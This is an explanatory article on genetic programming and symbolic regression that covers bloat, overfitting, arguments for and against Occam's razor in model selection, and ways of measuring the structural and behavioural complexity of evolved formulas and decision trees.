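# Occam's razor in evolved models: structural and behavioural complexity as guides to interpretability and overfitting

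## What is an evolved model, and what can make it complex?

Genetic programming is a family of search methods that breed computer programs or formulas. A run starts from a population of random candidates, favours those that do a given task better, and makes new candidates by recombining and altering them. John Koza set out the standard form of the method in a 1992 book. Trujillo (2026), in *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, reduces Koza's proposal to the two ideas of writing a solution as a tree of symbols and using artificial evolution to look for the right tree. One of the method's main uses is symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of measurements. Symbolic regression searches for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression fixes the form in advance (a straight line, for example) and adjusts only the numbers.

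People use symbolic regression largely because they can read the result. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) gives the example of a scoring equation that researchers evolved from electronic health records to predict which patients have treatment-resistant hypertension. But the search often finds several formulas that fit the data about equally well, and someone has to choose among them. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest of several models of comparable quality. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, which for an evolved model can be based on the formula as written or on the curve or surface that the formula produces.

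### A formula as a tree

*Model-based Problem Solving through Symbolic Regression via Pareto Genetic Programming* (Vladislavleva, 2008) uses the formula sin(x1·x2) as an example. As a tree, the formula has a single node at the top, the root, labelled "sine". Sine takes one input, so one branch leads down to a node labelled "multiply". Multiplication takes two inputs, so two branches lead down from there, one to x1 and one to x2. These end points are leaves, which always hold an input variable or a constant. The nodes above them are inner nodes, which hold operations. This tree therefore has four nodes (two inner nodes and two leaves) on three levels.

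A computer evaluates the tree from the bottom up. If x1 is 1 and x2 is 2, the multiplication node gives 2 and the root gives the sine of 2, about 0.91. Any node and everything below it form a subtree, so sin(x1·x2) contains four: the whole tree, x1·x2, and each leaf. Evolution cuts out whole subtrees and moves them around.

### One generation of evolution

Suppose we measure an output y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and get 0, 2, 6 and 12. The underlying rule is y = x + x², but the search is not given this rule. The permitted symbols are x, whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the population has only four members.

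The program first makes random trees. It picks a symbol for the root, then one for each open branch, until every branch ends in a leaf. It then scores each tree for fitness. A common score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the model's output and the measured value at each data point.

| Random tree | Outputs at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Mean squared error |
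|---|---|---|
| x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 10 |
| x·x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 3.5 |
| x + 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12.5 |
| x − 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 32.5 |

The program next selects parents. In the common method, tournament selection, it draws a few trees at random and takes the fittest as a parent, as *Evolutionary Discovery of Sequence Acceleration Methods for Slab Geometry Neutron Transport* (2025) explains. In this example, the first tournament compares x·x with x + 3, and the second compares x + x with x − 1. The fitter trees, x·x and x + x, become the parents.

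Crossover swaps a random subtree of one parent for a random subtree of the other. For example, it might swap the right-hand leaf of x + x for the whole of x·x. One child is then x + x·x, which fits all four points exactly, and the other is x, whose error of 24.5 is worse than either parent's. Crossover doesn't guarantee improvement, and neither does mutation, which replaces a random subtree of a single parent with a new random one. Mutating the left leaf of x·x into x + 3 gives (x + 3)·x and raises the error from 3.5 to 14.

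The last step determines which models stay in the population. Some systems keep only the children, while others pool parents and children and keep the best. In this case, pooling leaves x + x·x, x·x, x + x and x + 3, and the population's average error drops from about 14.6 to 6.5. The cycle then repeats.

Real runs are far larger and almost never this lucky. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) reports runs with 500 trees and tournaments of seven. Vladislavleva made 95% of each new population by crossover and 5% by mutation, and repeated each experiment 50 to 100 times because chance strongly affects any single run. Good constants are particularly hard to find. Early systems drew them at random and relied on selection to keep the good ones, whereas Aldeia notes that many current systems tune them with a separate numerical method.

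### Genotype and phenotype

Crossover and mutation edit the tree, but the error score depends only on the function the tree computes. In terms borrowed from biology, the tree is the genotype, including any parts that have no effect, and the function is the phenotype. A function of one input can be pictured as a curve, and a function of two inputs as a surface.

Many genotypes share one phenotype. The trees x + x·x and x·(x + 1) compute the same function, and each has five nodes. The tree (x + x·x) + (x − x) also computes it, since x − x is always zero, but has nine nodes. Vladislavleva points out that infinitely many expressions exist for each response surface (her term for the phenotype).

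Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, use "phenotype" differently, to mean what remains of the tree after removing code that does not affect the output. They record the outputs of every subtree on the training data and, where a large subtree and a small one give the same outputs, replace the large one with the small one. In the nine-node tree above, the whole tree and its left branch have identical outputs, so the procedure returns x + x·x. Unlike a curve, this is still an expression whose nodes can be counted. A "simple phenotype" may therefore be a short formula in one paper and a smooth curve in another.

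### Bloat

The useless x − x in that example is typical of what evolution produces. Bloat is growth in evolved models without a matching gain in fitness. Researchers noticed it early, and many call the ineffective code introns, again borrowing a term from biology. Banzhaf and Bakurov found on five benchmark datasets that the full trees often grew unchecked, while the effective trees inside them stayed much smaller.

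Why it happens is less settled. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, go through five theories and report no consensus among practitioners. With one older idea added, the main proposals are these:

- Hitchhiking: useless code happens to sit beside useful code in a fit tree, and crossover copies the two together.
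- Protection from crossover, or replication accuracy: the more ineffective code a tree carries, the likelier it is that a cut falls there and leaves the working part intact, so bulky trees tend to have fitter children.
- Removal bias: ineffective code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees, and swapping a small ineffective subtree for a bigger one adds nodes at no cost in fitness.
- Modification depth: the depth at which a change falls correlates with the fitness of the child, which extends the removal-bias argument.
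- The shape of the search space: any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones, so once improvements dry up, the population drifts among equally fit trees, most of them long.
- Crossover bias: crossover alone leaves the average size unchanged but produces many very small trees, which are too small to fit the data, so selection discards them and the average rises.

Several of these theories could be true together. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) sorts them by whether they depend on introns. The theories about protection and removal do, while the argument from the search space does not. All of them give selection a role, and Walter Tackett found evidence for that role in 1994. As Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise his work, average growth was proportional to the selection pressure, and bloat did not occur when the system ignored fitness. This counts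 against any theory in which random recombination alone makes trees grow. It also suggests that bloat will be hard to eliminate, because a useful search cannot ignore fitness. Trujillo (2026) still treats bloat as inherent to evolution under a fitness function and as one of the main obstacles to reading the results.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it reproduces noise or other accidents of the data used to build it, so that its error on new data is higher. To detect overfitting, one holds back some data and compares the error on it, called the test error, with the training error, which is the error on the data that guided the search. Suppose one formula has a training error of 0.8 and a test error of 0.9, while another has a training error of 0.1 and a test error of 9. A search that uses only training error will select the second, which is nearly useless for prediction. Dabhi and Chaudhary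 therefore recommend splitting the data into a training set for the search, a validation set for weeding out overfitted candidates, and a test set used only at the end to estimate how well the chosen model will predict unseen data.

Overfitting is different from bloat, though the two are easy to confuse because people often describe both as excess complexity. The nine-node tree is bloated, since four of its nodes do nothing, yet it makes exactly the same errors as the five-node version on any data, old or new. Its surplus is all in the genotype, whereas overfitting concerns the function itself. Whether curing one also helps with the other is an empirical question, and Dabhi and Chaudhary cite work in which eliminating one did not necessarily eliminate the other.

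### Trading accuracy against simplicity

Accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, so many systems keep a set of compromises instead of merging the two into one score. In an invented example, the first model has 3 nodes and an error of 10, the second has 9 nodes and an error of 4, and the third has 15 nodes and an error of 6. The third is both larger and less accurate than the second, so there is no reason to keep it. The second is said to dominate the third, which means it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The first and second models don't dominate each other, because the first is smaller and the second is more accurate. These two form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates.

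Vladislavleva suspects overfitting first in the models at one end of such a front, which have very low error and very high complexity. By her account, the most accurate model of a run is almost always there. Models at the other end are too compact to describe the data at all. The interesting models lie near the corner where both error and complexity are low. However, which models are on the front depends on how complexity is measured. A model that is on the front because it is short might not be if complexity were measured by how jagged its output is.

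### Interpretability, and two ways to be complex

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from inputs to output, predict what it will do with a new input, and check it against what they know. Vladislavleva calls it "a tricky notion" and admits that it is subjective, but says one can always tell when a model is uninterpretable. Her test is whether the model lets an observer form hypotheses about the problem. For example, an accurate formula might leave out x5, one of five available inputs, and contain x3 divided by x4 twice. An observer could then hypothesize that x5 probably does not matter and that the ratio may. She reports that in industry, accurate models often looked so obscure that it was infeasible to convince process engineers to run a plant with them.

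A formula is not interpretable just because it is written in symbols. Trujillo describes evolved models as potentially interpretable and says that most current approaches struggle to achieve this consistently. There is also no agreed way to measure interpretability. Researchers often use size as a proxy, and Aldeia complains that authors use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably while computing them differently.

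Most complexity measures fall into two families. Vladislavleva distinguishes the compactness of an expression from the smoothness of its response surface, and Dabhi and Chaudhary call these structural and behavioural complexity. Structural complexity concerns the compactness of the genotype and is measured on the written tree, for instance by counting nodes or levels. Behavioural complexity concerns the smoothness of the phenotype, or how curved or jagged the output is. Many papers call it functional complexity.

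Shorter models are not necessarily smoother, and in the 2008 thesis Vladislavleva blamed this for the erratic behaviour of some compact models outside their training range. This is hard to reconcile with Dabhi and Chaudhary's claim that measuring complexity in the genotype is generally equivalent to measuring it in the phenotype, which would make the choice between them mostly a matter of convenience. They allow exceptions for some classes of problem, where researchers prefer to measure the phenotype, but they do not say which classes they mean, and they give no experiment to support the claim.

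## Why prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models?

William of Occam's fourteenth-century maxim, "plurality should not be assumed without necessity", was about what kinds of things to believe in. Its use for choosing between models of the same data is modern. That use conflates two claims, which Sterkenburg (2023) distinguishes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, following a 1999 article by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. The first is that simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two models have the same training error, the simpler one will probably have the lower error on new data.

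The claim that simplicity is worth having for its own sake needs little defence. Even Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, accepts that a simple model is generally easier to understand, communicate and use. The claim that simpler models also predict more accurately could be false. Webb's testable version is that when two plausible models give identical answers on every training example, the simpler will do better on unseen examples more often than not. This can apply only to models that compute different functions, since a long and a short way of writing the same function make the same errors.

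### The counting argument

The best-known argument for the accuracy claim comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani prove a version of it in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*. The idea is that a bad model can fit the data by luck, but there are so few short models that probably none of the bad ones will.

Suppose each model classifies examples as yes or no and has a description in bits. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits, and so on. Including the empty string, there are 2^(L+1) − 1 strings of at most L bits, so fewer than 2^(L+1) models have descriptions that short.

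Now take one model whose true error, meaning its error rate over all the cases it might meet, is above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability below (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any bad model of at most L bits fits all m examples is at most

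2^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^m.

With 300 examples and ε = 0.1, a single bad model has a chance of at most 0.9^300 of fitting everything, which is about 2 in 100 trillion. The limit on description length then makes all the difference:

| Longest description allowed | Number of models (at most) | Chance that a bad one fits all 300 examples (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1 million | 4 in 100 million |
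| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | 4 in 100 |
| 60 bits | 2.3 million trillion | 43,000, so no guarantee |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the last row gives no information. A 60-bit model that fits all 300 examples may still be excellent, but this argument gives no reason to think so. Each extra bit doubles the bound and each extra example multiplies it by 0.9, so one more bit requires six or seven more examples to keep the same bound. For 60-bit models, about 450 examples would bring the bound down to 1%. If evolved formulas are built from eight symbols, each node takes three bits, so 20 bits are enough for six nodes and 60 bits for twenty.

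Blumer and colleagues' argument requires only that a model fit the data and be nearly as short as possible. This helps because finding the shortest model is often computationally hard, and an evolutionary search may not find it. But the model's description must still be short compared with the data. As Kearns and Vazirani point out, a lookup table that stores every training example always fits perfectly, but nobody would expect it to predict new examples.

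Three assumptions matter in practice. The analyst must fix the encoding before seeing the data, because otherwise they could give the shortest code to whichever model happened to fit. The examples must be independent draws from the same source as the future cases. The model must also fit the examples perfectly, which almost never happens with noisy measurements.

The requirement of a perfect fit is the easiest to drop. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a standard bound without it. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

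true error ≤ training error + Δ × √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of examples and Δ is the range of possible errors on a single example. With 300 examples, errors between 0 and 1, 99% confidence and equal weights for all models of up to 20 bits, the added term is about 0.18. For models of up to 60 bits it is about 0.28. This is a much weaker guarantee than the one for a perfect fit, but it degrades gradually as descriptions get longer. It also needs errors with a known maximum, which the squared error of a regression formula doesn't have unless someone caps it.

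### Few candidates or simple candidates?

The proof uses the shortness of the models only to count them. Judea Pearl published a related argument in 1978. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Pearl writes that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis" and that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) makes the same objection using deliberately absurd programs. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and allows only those whose number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the sample size. For p = 5 that number already has more than 2,000 digits, so nearly all of these rules are enormously long. But with 300 examples the set contains only 62 rules, one for each prime up to 300. The chance that at least one bad rule in the set fits all 300 examples is therefore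 at most 62 × 0.9^300, or about 1 in a trillion, a far better guarantee than for the 20-bit models.

Description length also depends on the language. Sterkenburg notes that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, one can design another in which it is complex. This matters in practice in genetic programming, because the analyst chooses the permitted symbols. The expression sin(x) takes two nodes if sine is permitted, but even a rough approximation takes many more if only addition and multiplication are available.

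In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) partly defend the preference for simpler models. They are responding to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who in 2020 proposed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and argued that it learns just as well. They first reply that there are no most complex hypotheses if descriptions can grow without limit. Shalizi thinks this reply is unfair because Herrmann's algorithms seem well defined, although they depend on the representation, as the original Occam algorithms do.

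Their other reply does not depend on that dispute. A small set of candidates is useful only if it contains a good model, and Shalizi's primes would help only someone who already knew that the answer had a prime number. A search ordered by length doesn't need such knowledge, because it can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the length limit until it finds a good model. Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard this as a practical advantage, and they agree with Herrmann that the theorem doesn't show that simpler hypotheses are more credible.

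So the counting argument mainly supports committing to a small set of candidates in advance, and length is a convenient way to choose that set. It is a weaker reason to pick the smaller of two finished formulas. If the analyst gave short formulas more weight beforehand, the shorter one gets a tighter guarantee on its error, but the longer one's actual error may be no higher.

In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos later shifted the emphasis from the model to the search, computing a model's expected error from the search steps that led to it. The same model can therefore have different expected errors depending on how the program found it. Two versions of this approach significantly improved the accuracy of a rule-learning program. The search also matters for evolved models, because a run of 500 trees over 100 generations can score up to 50,000 candidates, and each one might fit the data by chance.

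### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian gives each model a prior probability and then updates it according to how well the model predicted the data. The crude argument for simplicity is to assign simple models higher priors, which makes them end up more probable than equally accurate complex ones. This is circular, and would justify any other preference in the same way.

A better argument for the simpler model starts by treating both models as equally probable. Suppose the measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6. The simpler model is the straight line y = a·x, where a is a whole number from 1 to 10. The more complex one is the curve y = a·x + b·x², where a has the same range and b is a whole number from 0 to 9. Both fit perfectly when a = 2 and, for the curve, b = 0. But the line has 10 possible settings and the curve has 100, and only one setting of each gives these data. If all settings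 of a model are equally likely, the line had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the data and the curve had a 1 in 100 chance. The data therefore favour the line by ten to one, because the curve's probability is spread over more outcomes that didn't occur.

The result depends, however, on the priors for the constants. If the curve's prior puts half its probability on b = 0, the curve's chance of producing the data rises to 1 in 20, and the line's advantage falls to two to one. Wilson raises this objection to a well-known textbook example, in which the Bayesian calculation picks a polynomial of intermediate degree over a higher one. According to Wilson, this happens only because the prior is the same for the coefficients of high and low powers. With a prior that makes large high-power coefficients unlikely, the calculation could favour a polynomial of any degree.

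A Bayesian can reply that such assumptions belong in the prior, where they are explicit and open to challenge. That is reasonable, but it means the argument penalises formulas that spread their predictions widely, and a formula with many terms does not necessarily do that.

### No free lunch

The broadest objection to the accuracy claim comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. A task with three yes/no inputs has eight possible cases. If a learner has seen six of them, there are four ways to fill in the answers to the other two. Averaged over all four, every method of guessing gets half the answers right, whether it is based on simple rules, complex rules or a coin toss. Cullen Schaffer proved a general result of this kind in 1994. Domingos concluded that for every domain where the simpler model is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate.

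Webb opposes the accuracy claim, but he replies that real tasks are not drawn at random from all possible tasks. People set them up, choosing inputs they expect to be related to the output in a way the system can capture. They do not expect a learning program to predict the output of a random number generator.

Sterkenburg replies differently. No method can work in every situation, but a method can have a guarantee relative to the assumptions someone puts into it, and people always start with some assumptions. On this view, the justification for simplicity applies to the whole class of models under consideration. With a less flexible class, the analyst can be more confident of finding a model close to the best one in that class. How good that best model is depends on what the analyst knew about the problem.

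Both replies seem right. They limit the accuracy claim to the kinds of data people actually collect, and experiments can test it.

### Webb's experiments

Webb's experiments used decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests (such as whether attribute A is at most 5) until it reaches a leaf that names a class. The trees came from C4.5, a widely used program that stops adding tests once the tree fits the training data adequately. This leaves large regions of the input space with no training examples, and each region takes its class from whichever leaf covers it.

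Webb wrote an extension, C4.5X, that looks for such empty regions and checks whether nearby examples suggest a different class. In his illustration, C4.5 splits the data at A = 5 and labels everything below that value positive, based on three positive examples. But all five examples with B above 5 are negative. A new case with low A and high B therefore resembles the three positives in its A value and the five negatives in its B value. C4.5X scores the evidence for each class as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number of those that belong to the class. This gives 0.80 for positive and 0.86 for negative, so C4.5X adds a branch that labels the region negative.

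The new branches affect only regions with no training data, so the larger tree gives the same answers as the original on all the training data. Comparing the two is therefore an unusually clean test of the accuracy claim. If the claim is true, the original tree should usually do better on new data.

Webb used 13 public datasets, mostly medical. He split each at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and compared the programs both with and without pruning (C4.5's own procedure for cutting back its trees). In the resulting 26 comparisons, the larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in two. In most cases they had about 50% more nodes. These are some of the results without pruning:

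| Dataset | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, C4.5X | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, C4.5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 66.7 | 100.2 | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Glass type | 43.0 | 69.7 | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Pima diabetes | 164.8 | 238.8 | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Hypothyroid | 29.4 | 47.5 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

The gains are small (the largest is on the Cleveland dataset), but they are consistent enough to be evidence against the idea that a smaller tree is more accurate because it is smaller. They don't show that complexity is good in itself, because C4.5X adds a branch only when there is evidence for it. Webb says the results are not an argument against pruning. On eight of the 13 datasets, the extension worked better on pruned trees than on unpruned ones.

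A later analysis, which Webb lists in *Occam's Razor in Machine Learning*, found that the original technique worked mainly by reducing variance, the part of the error that comes from a model's sensitivity to the particular training sample. The technique made the trees larger and their predictions more stable, although people usually expect larger models to have more variance.

Other experiments with decision trees gave mixed results. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, constructed every tree consistent with the training data. By Webb's account, the smallest trees were less accurate than slightly larger ones on several artificial tasks, but follow-up work found that a preference for small trees worked well when the true rule was simple and badly when it was complex, much as the no-free-lunch results would suggest.

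Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled consistent trees for many real-world datasets and found that smaller ones tended to be more accurate, with a statistically significant correlation in most domains. This is compatible with Webb's result. Most large trees that fit the data probably contain arbitrary branches, so size is a useful sign of lower accuracy. Webb added branches for a reason, and the larger trees were more accurate. These results all come from decision trees, so tests on evolved formulas are needed to show how far they apply there.

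### Why so many models fit equally well

Equally accurate models are common, so the choice between them matters. The statistician Leo Breiman called their abundance the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. A finite, noisy dataset can't distinguish between models whose predictions differ by less than the noise, or differ only where there are no data.

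Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. They argue that when the ratio is large, the set is likely to include a simple model.

Their simplest argument treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models, and 1% of them have a true error close to the best possible. A random sample of 526 then misses all the good ones with probability 0.99^526, or about 0.5%. If 5% of the class is good, a sample of about 100 is enough, and if only 0.1% is good, it takes more than 5,000. When the sample does contain a good model, the best training error among the simple models will probably be close to the best true error in the complex class.

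Real short formulas are not a random sample of long ones, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They also give conditions that don't rely on sampling. Roughly, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model if the simple class can approximate every member of the complex class and small changes in a model cause only small changes in its error. But the strongest results concern true error, which nobody can observe.

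Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public datasets. In all 52, allowing more complexity at first reduced the best training error, while the share of good models stayed about the same or grew. After a certain point, the training error hardly changed and the share of good models fell. The level of complexity at that point was often a good one to choose.

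*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) passes on a rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't want to estimate the ratio. If several very different learning algorithms perform about equally well, a simpler model of similar accuracy may well exist. Consistent with this, Robert Holte found in 1993 that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex decision trees on a number of standard datasets, although Webb points out that they never beat the trees.

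This work supports a more modest case for Occam's razor than the accuracy claim. If a simple model predicts about as well as the best complex one, choosing the simple model loses little accuracy and makes the result easier for the reader to understand.

### Neural networks and the trouble with counting parameters

Large neural networks look like a counterexample to any link between simplicity and accuracy. They often predict well even though they can have far more parameters (numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could fit random labels, yet the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. Some networks also show double descent, in which test error falls, rises, then falls again as the number of parameters grows.

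Wilson argues that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, and that what matters is the model's bias towards some of the functions that fit the data over others. Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 15 and a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The polynomial can bend a great deal, but uses the higher powers only when the data require them. Wilson compared it with unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, on three problems of varying complexity and with different amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both every time. A similar polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, yet still gives a sensible curve when the data have a simple structure.

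The counting argument also holds here if one counts bits instead of parameters. An engineer can compress a trained network and use the file size in the bound in place of the description length. Wilson reports a case in which this guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters would have an error of no more than 16.6% on a standard ten-class image benchmark. Larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do, which would help to explain the second fall in double descent. Wilson says it is not yet known why they do.

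Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues reach a similar view in *Do Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor?* (2025). As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarise that work, networks have a strong built-in bias towards simple functions, which offsets the exponentially greater number of complex ones. On functions with yes/no inputs and outputs, the networks learned the simple ones well but did badly on the complex ones, which are the vast majority. Averaged over all such functions, they did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. Their success on real data therefore suggests that real data are unusually simple, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis see explaining this simplicity as the key open question.

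Counting parameters can also make a model look much simpler than it is. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of the family sin(αx), which has a single adjustable parameter, α. There are arbitrarily large sets of points on which the family can reproduce any pattern of yes or no labels by adjusting α, so it can fit pure noise at those points. Written as an evolved tree, sin(αx) has only four nodes, so a rule that favours small trees would accept it even when α is so large that the output oscillates many times between neighbouring data points.

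## How is the size of an evolved model measured?

The most common size score is node count, which many papers call length or size. It is the number of operations, variables and constants in the tree, so sin(αx) and sin(x1·x2) both have four nodes. The tree for sin(x1·x2) has a depth of three levels, although some programs count the steps between levels and give two. The formula has two operators and two distinct variables. Repeated variables count once, so x1·x1·x1 has only one distinct variable. The number of distinct variables is useful in practice because it shows how many quantities someone must measure to use the formula.

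Unlike these counts, expressional complexity reflects how the nodes are arranged, because it adds up the node counts of all the subtrees. For sin(x1·x2), the whole tree has 4 nodes, x1·x2 has 3 and each leaf has 1, so the total is 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9. Adding up the level of each node gives the same total (1 + 2 + 3 + 3), since a node belongs to its own subtree and to the subtree of every node above it. A node near the bottom of a deep tree therefore adds more to the total than one near the top.

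Two ways of adding four variables show the effect:

| Formula | Nodes | Levels | Operators | Distinct variables | Expressional complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2) + (x3 + x4) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 + 3 + 3 + 4×1 = 17 |
| ((x1 + x2) + x3) + x4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 + 5 + 3 + 4×1 = 19 |

The gap widens as trees grow. With eight variables, both trees have 15 nodes, but the balanced one scores 49 and the chain 71. Guido Smits and Mark Kotanchek introduced the measure as "visitation length". They wanted a single number that would favour small, flat and balanced trees, according to *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Burlacu, Kronberger and colleagues, 2019).

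Flatness matters most when the nested operations are hard to follow. Six alternating sines and exponentials nested around one variable also make a seven-node tree, with an expressional complexity of 28. For sums, though, the extra information is of doubtful value, because the two trees in the table compute the same function and a person would write both as x1 + x2 + x3 + x4. A system that lets addition take four inputs would store this sum as five nodes, with an expressional complexity of 9.

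### Weighted counts

A plain count of symbols treats an exponential and an addition as equally complex. Many systems instead give each symbol a weight and add up the weights. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, did this when evolving control formulas for tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Variables, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication have a weight of 1, division 2, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and absolute value 4, and an if-statement 5. They took these values from Eureqa, a commercial symbolic regression program. They used weights because the experts who receive the formulas can decide beforehand which symbols they are more likely to accept as interpretable.

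Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025), in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*, use a similar table:

| Symbol | Weight |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable, constant | 1 |
| Division, square | 2 |
| Sine, cosine | 3 |
| Exponential, logarithm, square root | 4 |

Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst give exp(x1) a score of 5 and x1 + x2 a score of 3, although exp(x1) has fewer nodes. They justify their scoring by "established conventions", citing earlier work on symbolic regression.

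Adding up weights still ignores nesting. Michael Kommenda and colleagues proposed a recursive measure in 2015 that starts at the leaves and computes each node's score from the scores of its inputs. Burlacu and colleagues, who include Kommenda, give these rules:

| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Variable | 2 |
| Addition, subtraction | Sum of the inputs' scores |
| Multiplication, division | Product of the inputs' scores, plus 1 |
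| Square | Input's score squared |
| Square root | Input's score cubed |
| Sine, cosine, tangent, exponential, logarithm | 2 to the power of the input's score |

For sin(x1·x2), each variable scores 2, the product scores 2×2 + 1 = 5, and the sine scores 2⁵ = 32. Moving the sine inward to get sin(x1)·x2 lowers the score to 9, because sin(x1) scores 2² = 4 and the product scores 4×2 + 1. Wrapping the original formula in an exponential gives exp(sin(x1·x2)), which has five nodes but scores 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

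These rules are meant to penalise nesting and non-linear symbols. Burlacu and colleagues say that the measure should push simpler functions towards the leaves and more complex ones towards the root. That is hard to reconcile with the example above, where the formula with the sine at the root scores higher.

Aldeia uses another recursive measure, from a 2019 paper by William La Cava and colleagues. It multiplies the weight of each operation by the sum of its inputs' scores. The weights are meant to represent how hard people find each operation to understand, but Aldeia calls them arbitrary, and the thesis contains two different sets. Sine and the logarithm have weights of 6 and 5 in the first set, and 5 and 9 in the second. The formula log(x1·x2) is therefore slightly simpler than sin(x1·x2) under the first set and nearly twice as complex under the second.

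The next table compares the measures. The last column uses Aldeia's first set of weights, in which variables and additions weigh 3 and multiplications weigh 4.

| Formula | Nodes | Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst | Kommenda | Aldeia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x1·x2) | 4 | 6 | 32 | 144 |
| sin(x1)·x2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 84 |
| (x1 + x2) + (x3 + x4) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 108 |
| ((x1 + x2) + x3) + x4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 198 |

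The chain of additions ties for simplest under Kommenda's rules but is the most complex under Aldeia's. Aldeia recognises this problem with sums and suggests letting addition and multiplication take more than two inputs, which would reduce the four-variable sum's score to 36.

The weights come from commercial software, convention and their designers' judgement. They may be sensible starting points, but they don't measure how difficult each symbol is for a reader, so a low score doesn't show that people will find a formula easier to understand.

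### Decision trees

The depth of a decision tree usually means the largest number of tests any case must pass through. The leaf count is the number of points where the tree gives an answer, and the total size is the number of tests plus leaves. If every test has two outcomes, the tree has one more leaf than it has tests, so leaf count and total size rank trees in the same order.

Depth can rank trees differently from the number of tests, leaves or nodes. Suppose one tree applies three tests to every case and branches fully each time, giving 7 tests, 8 leaves and 15 nodes. Another applies up to five tests to a case, but one of the two outcomes of each of the first four leads straight to an answer, giving 5 tests, 6 leaves and 11 nodes. The second tree is deeper but smaller. It leaves less to read for someone checking the whole model, but checking a single decision can take five tests, compared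 with three in the first tree.

Comparing a tree with a formula is harder still. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst point out that people usually judge decision trees by their number of nodes and linear models by their number of non-zero coefficients, which are not comparable. They describe a proposed alternative called decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for one new case. This measure reflects the effort of checking a single decision more than that of reading the whole model.

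### What changes the count

Many functions, such as sin(x), have a short formula only if the analyst permits the right symbol. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.24 + 1.76·tanh(x), which has six nodes, among its results. Without tanh, one could write the same curve as 2 − 3.52/(e^(2x) + 1), which has ten.

The number of nodes that squaring adds to a model depends on how the program represents it. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, a 2026 physics paper, uses PySR, a popular program that measures complexity by counting nodes, and gives 2·x + 3 and x²/y as examples of comparable complexity. Both have five nodes if x² is represented as "x to the power 2", with the 2 as a separate leaf. If the program has a dedicated square operation, x²/y has only four.

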